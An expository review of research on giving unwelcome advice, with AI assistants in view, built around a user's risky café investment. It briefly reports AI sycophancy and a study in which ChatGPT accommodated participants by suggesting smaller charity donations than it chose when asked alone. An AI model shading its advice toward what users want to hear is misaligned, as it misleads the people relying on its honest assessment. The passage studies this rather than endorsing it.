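# Directness and uptake when AI systems give unwelcome advice

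## What unwelcome advice is, and what it means for advice to be taken up

Unwelcome advice is advice that goes against what its recipient plans, believes or hopes to hear. A doctor gives it to a patient who would rather keep smoking, and an accountant gives it to a client whose business is failing. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude gives it when it advises a user against a seriously flawed plan. Linguists, psychologists and communication researchers have studied for decades how people give and receive advice. Most of their work concerns advice between humans, and comparable experiments with AI advisers are recent.

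Feng and Magen (2016), in *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, define advice as a recommendation about how someone with a problem should act, think or feel to deal with it. Locher and Limberg (2012), in *Introduction to advice in discourse*, start from the philosopher John Searle's older definition, "telling you what is best for you". By Searle's definition, advice differs from an order because the adviser claims that the action would benefit the recipient. Advice can therefore be wrong in a way that an order cannot, since the recipient may follow it exactly and end up worse off.

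Advice is unwelcome when its content disappoints the person receiving it, which can happen even when that person wanted advice and asked for it. It is easy to confuse with unsolicited advice, which is advice nobody asked for. Paik (2014), in *The Effects of Solicitation of Advice and Want for Advice*, surveyed 128 first-year graduate students about advice they had received, and separated asking for advice from wanting it, meaning wanting somebody's input before hearing it. Students felt the greatest threat to their freedom from advice they had neither wanted nor requested. Advice they had wanted but not requested did the least harm to their self-image, probably because many of them disliked asking and having to look incompetent.

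We use one constructed example throughout. A user has written a plan to put most of their retirement savings into a friend's new café, and asks an AI assistant to help polish it. The user hopes to hear that the plan reads well, but it risks money they will need in old age on one small business. A warning would be both unsolicited and unwelcome, but an assistant that only edited the plan would fail to mention this risk, which matters more than the wording.

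### Honesty, directness and controlling language

Honesty means saying what the adviser believes is true and leaving out nothing that matters to the decision. Directness means stating the judgement and the recommendation explicitly instead of hinting at them. Controlling language, such as "you must", denies the recipient a choice. Suppose the assistant thinks poorly of the café plan and replies, "I think this plan is unsound. If the café fails, you lose most of your retirement savings. I would put in only what you can afford to lose." This reply is honest and direct, and it contains no controlling language. Each version below changes one of these three properties.

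| Change | Wording |
|---|---|
| Honesty removed | "I think this plan is sound. I would go ahead with it." |
| Directness removed | "If the café fails, you lose most of your retirement savings. Some investors put in only what they can afford to lose." |
| Controlling language added | "I think this plan is unsound. If the café fails, you lose most of your retirement savings. You must not put in more than you can afford to lose." |

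The false version is just as direct as the original, so directness does not guarantee truth. The hinting version keeps the facts, but the user has to work out that a remark about other investors is a judgement on this plan, and someone hoping for approval may not make that connection. The commanding version adds no information and risks provoking reactance, the psychologists' term for the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose.

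Grammar is a poor guide to these differences. Locher and Limberg argue that the force of a phrase depends on what people expect in the setting where it occurs. In their examples from an American health advice column for students, "Surround yourself with life" is an imperative that few readers would take as an order, and "Can you drop the class?" is a question that works as a recommendation.

The definition of honesty needs adjusting for AI systems, since it is unclear what they "believe". A workable substitute for belief is the assessment the system gives when nobody has signalled which answer they would like.

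### Why advice was difficult before AI

Advisers faced the café problem long before computers. Much of the trouble comes from what sociologists and linguists call face, which is a person's wish to be approved of (positive face) and to be left free to choose (negative face). Advice puts pressure on both. Feng and Magen explain that it implies the recipient lacks knowledge or cannot cope alone, and that it can feel like an attempt to run the recipient's life.

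An adviser may have to choose between being honest and being supportive. A friend who hears about the café can say that it sounds risky, or can share the excitement. McDaniel, Guthrie and Kunkel (2018), in *You look fine*, interviewed 20 young women about the white lies they told their best friends. The women lied to protect a friend's self-image or good mood, and to give support. The interviews were short and all took place at one university, so the study illustrates the motive but cannot show how common it is. The conflict may be smaller than advisers fear. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, draw on earlier experiments to argue that people overestimate the harm honesty will do and underestimate its benefits.

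Advice can also come across as help or as interference, whatever the adviser intends. Feng and Magen asked students and members of the public to write replies to a friend who complained about, say, a tedious job, without requesting advice. About 70% of the replies contained advice anyway. Hsieh and Kramer (2021), in *Social Support*, describe research on couples in which one partner had suffered a heart attack. Well-meant support could strike the patient as nagging or controlling. They also report a study that followed 68 couples while one partner studied for the New York bar examination. Examinees who noticed that they had received support tended to be more anxious and depressed the next day. In the final week, the best results were associated with support that the partner reported giving and the examinee did not notice. This pattern does not prove that visible help causes distress, because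 partners may help more visibly when they see a bad day coming. Some help also cannot go unnoticed, such as a warning about a person's savings.

Asking for advice and taking it can express respect and gratitude, but recipients reserve the right to decide for themselves. An adviser may feel slighted when a friend listens politely and opens the café anyway, though the friend had promised only to listen. These tensions also vary with culture. Locher and Limberg note that the view of advice as delicate and risky comes from research on Anglo-Western cultures, and that advice can also express solidarity.

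### What an AI assistant is

People now take personal decisions of this kind to AI systems. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% reported asking a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. The sample was small and used chatbots heavily for other purposes, so the figures describe regular users better than the general public.

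An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that developers first train on very large collections of text to predict what comes next. At that stage the model can continue a text in almost any voice, and further training gives it the manner of an assistant. In preference training, developers adjust the model towards the answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate higher. They can also train it on written principles. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the model use a document called a constitution to critique and revise its own answers during training. Whether an assistant volunteers a warning about a café, and how bluntly, therefore depends largely on its developers' choices and any instructions that a business or user adds. Some of the developers' choices can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more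 than is warranted.

The developers' published aims contain the old dilemmas in a new form. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful" while also being honest, thoughtful and concerned for the world. The blogger Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage that rules out even the white lie of claiming to love a disappointing gift, a stricter standard than McDaniel's interviewees kept with their best friends. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI writes that its models should help users make their own best decisions and give critical feedback when appropriate. Most of the framework consists of defaults that developers and users can override. These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, not of how their assistants behave with a hopeful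 user.

### From message to benefit

Uptake means that the recipient does what the adviser recommended. Between the assistant's reply and any benefit to the café investor lies a chain of six links:

1. The user keeps reading instead of closing the window or asking another assistant.
2. The user understands that the reply is a warning about this plan.
3. The user accepts that the warning is correct.
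4. The user intends to act on it, for instance by investing a much smaller sum.
5. The user acts, which may mean an awkward conversation with the friend.
6. The user is better off than they would otherwise have been.

Losses along the chain multiply, so if four in five users passed each link, only about a third would act. Wording that strengthens one link can also weaken another. For example, a command makes the danger clear but may provoke the user into defending the plan, and a gentle hint may keep the user reading without alerting them to the danger. Action also comes in degrees, so someone who halves the investment has taken up part of the advice.

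Researchers have mostly measured the middle of this chain, or something outside it. MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, had students discuss a real problem with a friend for up to 15 minutes, and analysed questionnaires from the 244 who received advice. The questionnaires measured perceived helpfulness, meaning how good or useful recipients rate the advice, usually straight after getting it. They also measured intention to act, with statements such as "I plan to follow the advice I was given". The two scores correlated at 0.36, so differences in how highly students rated the advice accounted for only about 13% of the differences in their intentions. The researchers collected both scores straight after the conversation and did not check what anyone later did. Much of the advice was also welcome, as students tended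 to agree that they had already planned to do what was recommended. Findings from such conversations may therefore not apply to the café user.

Neighbouring fields have the same gap. Locher and Limberg acknowledge that linguists who study advice do not generally check whether anybody takes it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared human and AI replies to people seeking help online. It measured perceived quality and preference but, as the researchers state, not later changes in behaviour or well-being. Even when a study reports "uptake", the word may not mean that people acted on the advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants discussed their personal relationships with an AI model over five days and reported their "advice uptake" immediately after a session, when they had had little chance to act on it.

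An experiment with real money shows that people can trust an adviser more and find the advice more convincing without a clear change in what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss the choice first in a live chat with ChatGPT, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide alone. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as more trustworthy and the advice as more convincing than those who talked to a person did, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, a large difference in research of this kind. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically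 significant. The data support "no effect" only weakly to moderately, so a small effect remains possible.

The chat records may explain why the better-liked adviser had no more effect than the other. When advisers named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model the donation question outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. If so, part of the loss came before the first link, because the assistant recommended giving less than it chose to give when asked alone. The experiment did not test unwelcome advice, though, because hardly any adviser, human or AI, openly challenged what the participant wanted to do. It therefore doesn't show whether a plain objection would have changed how much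 participants gave.

More uptake is also not always better, because accepting advice helps the recipient only when the advice would improve their decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines an AI adviser for personal finance that sometimes withheld its advice, as a system might when the quality of that advice is doubtful. The abstentions raised acceptance of advice among users with high perceived expertise and tended to lower it among users with low perceived expertise. The study's exploratory evidence also points to greater acceptance of advice that would improve the decision, and to more accurate decisions by users with high perceived expertise.

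The café user may have a generous pension that the plan never mentions. The warning would then rest on a false picture of what they stand to lose, and ignoring it could be sensible. A bad choice can turn out well by luck, so the café's later success or failure doesn't settle whether the advice was right. The advice should be judged by whether the recommended action was the better bet, given what the adviser knew and could have found out by asking.

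## Why people act on advice: efficacy and feasibility of the recommended action

The recipient also has to judge whether the recommended action is worth taking. Someone who accepts that the café plan is dangerous may still ignore the assistant's warning if investing less seems pointless, or if they cannot face telling their friend. Researchers discuss the first obstacle in terms of efficacy (how likely the action is to solve the problem) and the second in terms of feasibility (whether the recipient can carry it out).

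Efficacy and feasibility are central to advice response theory, which communication researchers proposed in 2010. Many earlier studies had each looked at a single influence on how people respond to advice, such as politeness or expertise. The theory sorts these influences into groups. Advice content covers whether the recommended action is effective, feasible and free of drawbacks, and whether it matches what the recipient already planned to do. Politeness covers how wording can protect the recipient's face. Adviser traits are expertise, trustworthiness, likeability and similarity to the recipient.

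The theory also separates three outcomes: how good recipients think the advice is (a form of perceived helpfulness), how able they feel to cope with the problem, and whether they intend to act. Content should matter most for intention, because people deciding whether to act have to think about the action itself. Politeness and adviser traits should matter more for how good the advice seems and how the recipient feels afterwards. The effect of adviser traits should be mostly indirect, since the same suggestion may sound more effective coming from someone the recipient trusts.

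### Friends discussing real problems

MacGeorge and colleagues tested these predictions in their laboratory conversations between friends. In each of 359 pairs, both friends listed several unresolved problems, and a research assistant picked the most serious one they had not discussed with each other. The other friend then brought it up, but had not been told to give advice. The table shows how the 244 students who received advice judged it, and how those judgements correlated with the three outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

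| Judgement of the advice | Rated quality | Coping | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could solve the problem (efficacy) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The recipient could do it (feasibility) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| It had no serious drawbacks | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| It matched the recipient's existing plan | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| It made the recipient feel good about themselves | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
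| It did not suggest that they lacked ability | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| It left them free to choose | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Of the seven judgements, efficacy was most strongly related to people's intention to follow the advice. The rated quality of the advice was most strongly related to feeling good about oneself, a sign of polite advice.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate what content, politeness and adviser traits each contribute when the other two stay constant. Among students with equally polite advice and similar advisers, those who rated the content one standard deviation higher intended to act 0.75 standard deviations more strongly. On the same scale, politeness had coefficients of 0.71 for rated quality and 0.51 for coping, but it had no significant link to intention (−0.13). Content had no significant link to rated quality or coping, and adviser traits had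 no significant direct link to any of the three outcomes.

If these numbers are taken at face value, polite wording makes people like advice and feel better, while a workable action makes them intend to follow it, and neither has the other's effect. An adviser who wanted people to follow the advice could then stop worrying about politeness, and ratings of advisers would mostly measure how polite they were.

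### How far the split holds

In the raw figures, all three politeness measures in the table have statistically significant correlations with intention (0.32, 0.14 and 0.29). These links disappear only when the model controls for content.

This happens because students who thought their advice was polite usually thought its content was good as well, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two in the model. Politeness can therefore correlate with intention simply because it correlates with content. Multiplying 0.73 by content's coefficient of 0.75 gives about 0.55, and adding politeness's own coefficient of −0.13 leaves an overall correlation of roughly 0.4 between politeness and intention. The same reasoning applies to content and rated quality. Efficacy correlates with quality at 0.42, but politeness accounts for nearly all of that in the model.

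Separating the effect of politeness from that of content requires cases in which they diverge, such as a rude friend with an excellent idea. Friends who volunteer for a study together probably supply few such cases, so the estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect of politeness on intention is −0.13, and its p-value of 0.36 implies a margin of error of about 0.28 either way. The effect could therefore be anything from about −0.4 to a small positive effect of about 0.15. The researchers also had to adjust their model before it fitted the data acceptably. One adjustment allowed for overlap between feasibility, which the theory classes as content, and not feeling incompetent, which it classes as politeness. The overlap makes sense, since advice that people cannot carry out may well make them feel inadequate.

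The direction of causation is also uncertain. Students answered all these questions in one sitting, so a student who had already decided to talk to a flatmate about the rent may have rated that advice as effective because of the decision.

Other studies support a weaker version of the split. In *Advice Response Theory*, Vu, Li and High (2025) combined existing research in a series of meta-analyses. Content influenced intention more strongly than it influenced rated quality or coping, while politeness and adviser traits influenced quality and coping more than intention. These are differences of degree, so politeness may still have some effect on intention. Vu and colleagues also compared the theory's usual causal order, from adviser to message to outcome, with four alternatives, and neither the adviser nor the message was consistently the more direct cause. The balance may also vary between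 cultures. In *Examining Cultural Similarities and Differences in Responses to Advice* (2011), 262 American and 319 Chinese students recalled advice about a personal problem. Content outweighed adviser traits in both groups, but content was more strongly linked to intention among the Americans than among the Chinese students, and the reverse was true of adviser traits.

Manners generally matter little for whether people act on advice, but shame may be an exception. *Situating Advice Response Theory in a Cultural and Relational Context* (2020) surveyed 275 Hispanic adults, most of them young, about their parents' advice on physical activity. Participants were more likely to follow advice when they thought it would work, and also when it did not insult or shame them. Respectful advice was also associated with a greater impact on their exercise. Parents commenting on their children's bodies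 and habits have more opportunity to offend than the friends in the laboratory, who may have given too little offence for such an effect to appear. Most students there firmly rejected the idea that the advice had made them look incapable.

### Experiments that change the message

To find out whether explaining that an action will work makes people more willing to take it, researchers have to vary the explanation and keep the rest of the advice the same, which surveys cannot do. Feng and Burleson (2008), in *The Effects of Argument Explicitness on Responses to Advice in Supportive Interactions*, did this with 248 college students, who imagined having a problem and read a friend's advice about it. The advice varied in whether it explained why the action would work, explained how the student could do it, dealt with its possible drawbacks, and was phrased politely. Each of these four features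 improved the advice's rated quality, coping and intention to act. They did so largely by changing the corresponding belief. For instance, explaining why the action would work led students to see it as more effective.

Feng, Jang and colleagues tested the same four additions with American and Chinese students and found that all four helped in both cultures. The students imagined that they had failed an exam and that a friend recommended talking to the professor, studying with others or dropping the course. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the 16 possible combinations of additions, from none to all four. If the friend recommended seeing the professor, a sentence on efficacy might be "She can show you where you lost the marks", and one on feasibility might be "She has office hours on Tuesday, and you don't need an appointment."

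This is weaker confirmation than it seems. The American half of the comparison is probably not new, so only the Chinese results are an independent test. The American sample has 248 students, the same number as the 2008 experiment, and *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, Feng's doctoral dissertation, describes a single study with 248 American and 227 Chinese students.

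The experiments conflict with the survey of friends on one point, since polite phrasing did raise intention to act. The experiments are stronger evidence about cause, because random assignment separates the effect of politeness from the effect of good content. But the students were only imagining an exam, so they could state an intention without having to follow through. They also had no plan of their own that the advice would have required them to give up.

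These experiments varied what the friend said about the recommended action, not how good the action was. Saying that an action will work would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too, so using this technique is honest only if the claim is honest.

### Warnings with and without a remedy

Health researchers have run many more experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that warn people of a danger to change their behavior. The café warning resembles one because it pairs a danger (losing the savings) with a remedy (investing less). These researchers use "response efficacy" for the belief that the remedy works, which is what efficacy means here. They use "self-efficacy" for a person's belief that they can carry out the remedy, which is close to feasibility.

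In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough that the average person who received the message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message included a statement that the recommended action works or that the audience can manage it. It was also larger for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising. This suggests that advice about a single investment would have more effect than advice about a daily habit.

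Researchers disagree about what happens when a warning offers no such assurance. For *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found six experiments that had varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies indicate that the message raises efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues agreed that warnings without efficacy statements are weaker, but found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

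The two teams were partly answering different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. Peters and colleagues came closer to measuring uptake, but six experiments are weak evidence for a general rule. Results from individual experiments are mixed. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues list, a stronger threat made no difference to intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large difference when it was high (0.81), with about 280 people in each comparison. But in Ordoñana and colleagues' 2009 experiment on tetanus vaccination, the warning worked about equally well without an efficacy message (0.59) and with one (0.52), though each comparison had fewer than 50 people.

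Prior belief may explain some of this variation. When a message doesn't mention efficacy, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs, and many already believe that vaccines work. Saying that the remedy works should therefore make the most difference when the recipient doubts it or has never considered it. The café user, for example, has probably never thought of making a smaller investment.

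Studies also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, coded the wording of the messages behind 158 comparisons with almost 20,000 participants. Fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they said that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference. By Bigsby and Albarracín's summary, an older meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that both kinds of statement had nearly the same effect on behaviour, 0.26 and 0.25 standard deviations. The review *Sixty years of fear appeal research* concludes instead that information about people's own ability is especially important.

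Part of the answer may be that telling doubtful readers "You can easily do this" does not convince them. If so, a study that classifies messages by what they say would show no benefit from such reassurance, even though real confidence helps. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), a meta-analysis of experiments that had succeeded in making people take a risk more seriously, found the largest effects when people also gained confidence in both the remedy and their own ability. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bigsby and Albarracín counted practical instructions as well as reassurance. The evidence for spelling out feasibility is therefore weaker than the evidence for spelling out efficacy. Reducing the burden of the action looks more promising, since warnings in the 2014 meta-analysis also had larger effects when the recommended action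 demanded less of people.

In the same meta-analysis, when perceived risk, belief in the remedy and belief in one's ability all rose together, intentions changed by 0.98 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.45. Even this combination, the most effective one, changed behaviour only about half as much as intentions. The figure for intentions comes from only seven comparisons, according to Bigsby and Albarracín's summary.

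### A referral presented as good news

In an observational study, *Relationship Between Clinician Language and the Success of Behavioral Weight Loss Interventions*, Albury, Webb and colleagues examined unwelcome advice and its consequences a year later. They analysed recordings of 87 English general practitioners talking to 246 patients with obesity who had come about something else. At the end of the appointment, the doctor brought up the patient's weight and offered a free place on a 12-week programme of weekly group sessions. Half of these conversations lasted less than 80 seconds. The offer was the same for every patient, but the doctors chose how to present it.

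The researchers sorted the conversations into three styles without knowing how the patients had fared. In the "good news" style, the doctor presented the programme as an opportunity, talked about the benefits of losing weight, and spoke quickly and brightly. In the "bad news" style, the doctor began with the patient's weight as a medical problem, stressed the effort ahead, and sounded hesitant or regretful. The neutral style had few of these features. A second researcher recoded 20 of the conversations and agreed on 18. The results below are adjusted for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and starting weight, and for how deprived their area was.

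| | Good news | Bad news | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 62 | 82 | 102 |
| Agreed to attend | 98% | 68% | 73% |
| Attendance compared with neutral | +45 points | −1 point | n/a |
| Average weight change after 12 months | −4.8 kg | −2.7 kg | −1.2 kg |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 41% | 41% | 23% |
| Satisfied with the conversation | 97% | 90% | 92% |

The difference in attendance is very large for a conversation of a minute or two, and even the low end of its confidence interval is 34 percentage points. Patients who heard good news also lost 3.6 kg more than those who heard the neutral version, although that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.6 to 6.6 kg). They lost 2.1 kg more than patients who heard bad news, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bad news matched good news in the share of patients who lost at least 5% of their weight.

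Among the patients who enrolled, average weight loss was 4.8 kg after good news, 5.9 kg after bad news and 2.9 kg after the neutral version. Good news seems to have led more people to enroll, without making them do better afterward. However, only 26 patients enrolled after bad news, and they may have been unusually determined.

Satisfaction hardly varied between groups. After each conversation, patients rated how helpful and appropriate it had been, and at least 90% in every group counted as satisfied, which left little room for a difference to appear. A clinic that relied on those ratings would have concluded that all three styles worked equally well and missed a 45-point gap in attendance.

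The doctors' style may not have caused the gap, because they did not choose it at random. A doctor may sound cheerful because the patient already seems keen. Albury and colleagues reduced this problem by coding only what the doctor said before the patient first reacted to the offer. But they had no information on how well the doctor and patient knew each other or on the patient's other illnesses, and 57 of the 246 patients lacked complete follow-up data. The researchers call for a trial.

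The good-news style also raises a problem of honesty, because doctors who used it commonly played down the effort involved and the patient's health problems. One described blood pressure as "a bit borderline", and they rarely mentioned that the patient had obesity. Someone deciding whether to join a programme needs to know how hard it will be and how much is at stake, and British guidelines tell clinicians to discuss the effort and commitment required. Albury and colleagues argue that their results contradict that guidance, because emphasis on effort was typical of the bad-news style. An assistant could emphasise benefits and offer concrete help without misleading anyone, but copying the rest of the style would mean withholding important facts. It is unclear how much of the 45 points depended on withholding them.

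The patients may also have been easier to persuade than the café user. Most people with obesity are trying to lose weight at any given time, so although the subject was unwelcome, the doctor was offering many of them a better way to reach a goal they already had.

### Why unwelcome advice starts at a disadvantage

Unwelcome advice often contradicts what the recipient already planned to do. Among the 244 students, agreement between the advice and their existing plan correlated at 0.30 with intention to follow the advice, but at only 0.09 with its rated quality. A person can apparently think well of advice that goes against their plans and still not intend to follow it. For example, the café user might sincerely call the warning thoughtful and then transfer the money.

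Some of that link to intention is nearly circular. A student who already planned to drop a course would naturally say they intended to follow advice to drop it, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Studies that include many such students therefore overstate the effect of advice. Recipients of unwelcome advice had no such plan, so the advice has to change their minds.

Advice that contradicts a person's plan may also seem less effective and less feasible. Students who thought the advice matched their plan tended to rate it higher on both, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24. In Guntzviller, Ratcliff and Pusateri (2021), people who thought an adviser wanted to support their existing course tended to see the advice as more effective and more respectful, and they reported better outcomes. The café user knows that the assistant is arguing against their plan, and may judge its arguments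 more harshly as a result.

The assistant is also at a disadvantage when the user isn't open to advice. In *Understanding advice in supportive interactions* (2004), 280 people described advice they had recently received about a personal problem. Their reactions were most consistently linked to how open they had been to advice and whether the recommended action seemed free of drawbacks. The café user has asked for editing and may not be open to a verdict on the plan at all. High stakes may not make the user weigh the assistant's arguments more carefully, either. Advice response theory predicts that people scrutinise content more when a problem is serious, but MacGeorge and colleagues found no such effect on intention to act on the advice.

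The user may not think there is a problem. Advice is effective only if it solves a particular problem, and this user wants to make the plan read well, which a smaller investment does not do. It becomes a solution only once the user sees the danger to their retirement. This fits the finding of Peters and colleagues that efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high. An assistant that suggested a smaller investment without first explaining the danger would be offering a solution to a problem the user did not see.

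### The café warning with efficacy and feasibility spelled out

The direct reply to the café user gave no reason to think investing less would solve the problem and no help with doing it. The version below keeps the reply's three sentences and adds both.

| Part of the reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Judgement, danger and recommendation | "I think this plan is unsound. If the café fails, you lose most of your retirement savings. I would put in only what you can afford to lose." |
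| Efficacy | "As long as you don't guarantee the café's debts, that sum is the most it can cost you. The rest of your savings would survive even if the café closed in its first year." |
| Feasibility | "To find the sum, we need what you expect to spend in retirement, your pension and your total savings. If you give me those figures, I can work it out with you now." |
| Drawbacks | "You would own a smaller share if the café does well, and your friend might have to find another investor." |
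| The friend's competing advice | "Your friend may be right that the café will make money. I would still want you to be safe if it doesn't." |
| Agreement with the user's own aims | "You would still be backing your friend. You could tell them, 'I want to be part of this, and this is the amount I can put in.'" |

The new version is as direct as the old one and contains no controlling language. It describes the danger before the remedy so that the user can see what problem the remedy solves. The offer to do the calculation makes the action easier instead of just assuring the user that it is easy, and the suggested words for the friend help with what may be the hardest step. The reply admits the drawbacks because a user who discovered them alone might distrust the rest. It mentions the friend's view because the user has almost certainly already heard a confident case for the café. *On the interdependence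 of conflicting advice messages* (2025) extends advice response theory and recommends that advisers address such competing recommendations when they make their own.

The rewrite is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it. It is also nearly six times as long as the original reply, and some users will stop reading before they reach the useful part. An assistant might do better to send the first three rows and then send the rest after the user replies.

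Each addition also has to be true for this user. The limit on losses holds only if the user has not guaranteed the café's debts, so the sentence includes that condition. If the calculation shows that the user can't afford to lose anything, the assistant has to say so and drop the line about putting in a smaller amount, even though it makes the advice easier to accept. The assistant could still suggest ways to help the friend without risking the savings, such as working on the business plan together.

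## Politeness: what softening protects and what it hides

Most people soften unwelcome advice, even when the warning is sound and the remedy workable. The best-known account of how they do so is *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. It starts from two wishes, to be approved of (positive face) and to act freely (negative face), and calls anything that threatens either one a face-threatening act.

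The café warning threatens both kinds of face. "I think this plan is unsound" implies that the café user has judged badly, which threatens positive face. "I would put in only what you can afford to lose" presses them to give up something they had decided to do, which threatens negative face. Praising the plan would ease only the first threat. Advisers also have face to protect, since someone who predicts that the café will fail looks foolish if it thrives.

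### From the size of the threat to the choice of words

In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers judge how serious a threat is by adding three things:

weight of the threat = social distance + power + imposition

Social distance is how little the two people know each other. Power means the listener's power over the speaker, so it is high when an employee corrects a manager. Imposition is how demanding or offensive the act itself is, which varies between cultures.

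Suppose we score each factor from 1 to 5. An old friend warning the café user might score 1 for distance, 1 for power and 4 for imposition, a total of 6. A junior bank adviser giving the same warning to a wealthy client might score 4 on all three, a total of 12. The formula predicts that the bank adviser will be far more guarded, although the savings are in equal danger. It also predicts that anyone will be more guarded about a retirement plan than about a spelling mistake.

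The speaker then chooses among five strategies, which *Affectionate expressions as face threatening acts* describes as ranked from least to most polite. The least polite is the bald statement, such as a professor telling a student "This essay is terrible".

| Strategy | What the speaker does | The café warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bald statement | Says it without softening | "This plan is unsound. Put in only what you can afford to lose." |
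| Positive politeness | Says it, and shows liking or respect | "It's generous to back a friend, and you've costed the equipment carefully. But I think the plan is unsound, and I would put in only what you can afford to lose." |
| Negative politeness | Says it, and leaves room to refuse | "You asked me only to edit this, and the decision is yours. I think the plan is unsound, and I would put in only what you can afford to lose." |
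| Hint | Leaves the listener to work it out | "Many cafés close within a few years. Do you have other savings?" |
| Silence | Does not say it | "Here is the edited plan." |

The two polite versions contain the same judgement and recommendation as the bald one, so they are equally direct. If the user takes offence at the hint, the adviser can claim it was an innocent question, but the user can just as easily treat it as one. Silence ranks as the most polite strategy, but with this much money at risk it is dishonest.

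So the ranking shows how well each strategy protects face, but it is a poor guide to how much of the message each one preserves. Negative politeness is the difficult case because it covers two different techniques. One leaves the decision to the user, as in the table. The other is hedging, as in "This might possibly be a little risky", which reduces the pressure on the user by weakening the claim.

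### What politeness does for the recipient

Advice researchers usually measure three kinds of politeness. In their study of friends, MacGeorge and colleagues asked about solidarity (showing that the other person is liked and included), approbation (showing that they are competent) and tact (leaving their choice open). The first two protect positive face and the third protects negative face. An assistant could show solidarity by writing "I can see why you want to help your friend", approbation by praising the user's careful cost estimates, and tact by acknowledging that the money is the user's to invest. Students' ratings of the three were correlated at 0.45 to 0.54, so those who felt liked also tended to feel respected and free to choose.

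It is less certain that polite phrases produce these feelings. In *The impact of politeness and relationship on perceived quality of advice*, Goldsmith and MacGeorge (2000) gave 384 students one of 16 imagined situations, which varied the adviser's power and closeness. Each student then read one of 48 messages using different politeness strategies. Students who felt that a message showed regard for their face also rated it as more effective. But no strategy consistently produced that feeling or a higher rating, and neither did the adviser's power or closeness. This counts against the theory, because two of the three terms in its formula failed to predict how threatening the advice seemed. Each message had only about eight readers on average, so the study is weak evidence about any one message, but a large general advantage for one strategy should have been visible.

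Eickholt (2013), in *Face Threat, Face Support, and Advice Effectiveness Following Infidelity*, found much the same among 213 people who described advice they had received after an infidelity. The type of message made no significant difference, but those who felt the advice threatened their face rated it as less effective. In both studies the same people judged the politeness and the advice, so good advice may have seemed more polite.

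In Feng's experiment, participants did rate the same advice higher when it was phrased politely. But that experiment used a single scenario, and Goldsmith and MacGeorge's 16 situations were a harder test of whether a strategy works in general.

The adviser's apparent goals may explain some of the inconsistency. Zhang (2024) reports that Goldsmith criticized politeness theory in 2000 for locating the threat in the utterance instead of in the speaker's goals, and for neglecting what people infer about those goals from the order of a conversation. A warning may seem helpful in answer to "Is this wise?" but seem like interference in reply to a request for editing.

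Small talk can also soften advice without changing its content. Chen, Guo and Duan (2022), in *How and when phatic communion enhances advice taking*, studied talk that serves the relationship and carries no information, such as a remark about the weather. People took more of the advice when it came with small talk, apparently because the advice then threatened their positive face less. This happened only when adviser and recipient were unfamiliar with each other. An AI assistant is arguably a stranger to a new user. But one of the two main experiments used a numerical estimation task, and people give up much less when they revise an estimate than when they abandon a plan they care about.

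The clearest benefit of politeness may be to how recipients feel, as in the friends' conversations. In *Understanding advice in supportive interactions*, politeness strongly influenced how well the advice helped people cope, but its influence on the other outcomes was less consistent. That is a good reason to be polite to someone who has just learned that their retirement plan is dangerous, even if politeness does little to strengthen their intention to act.

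### One hedge, two meanings

The drawback of softening is easiest to see in the word "possibly". In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then, separately, from deafness. Half the participants saw deafness first. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or was trying to break the news tactfully.

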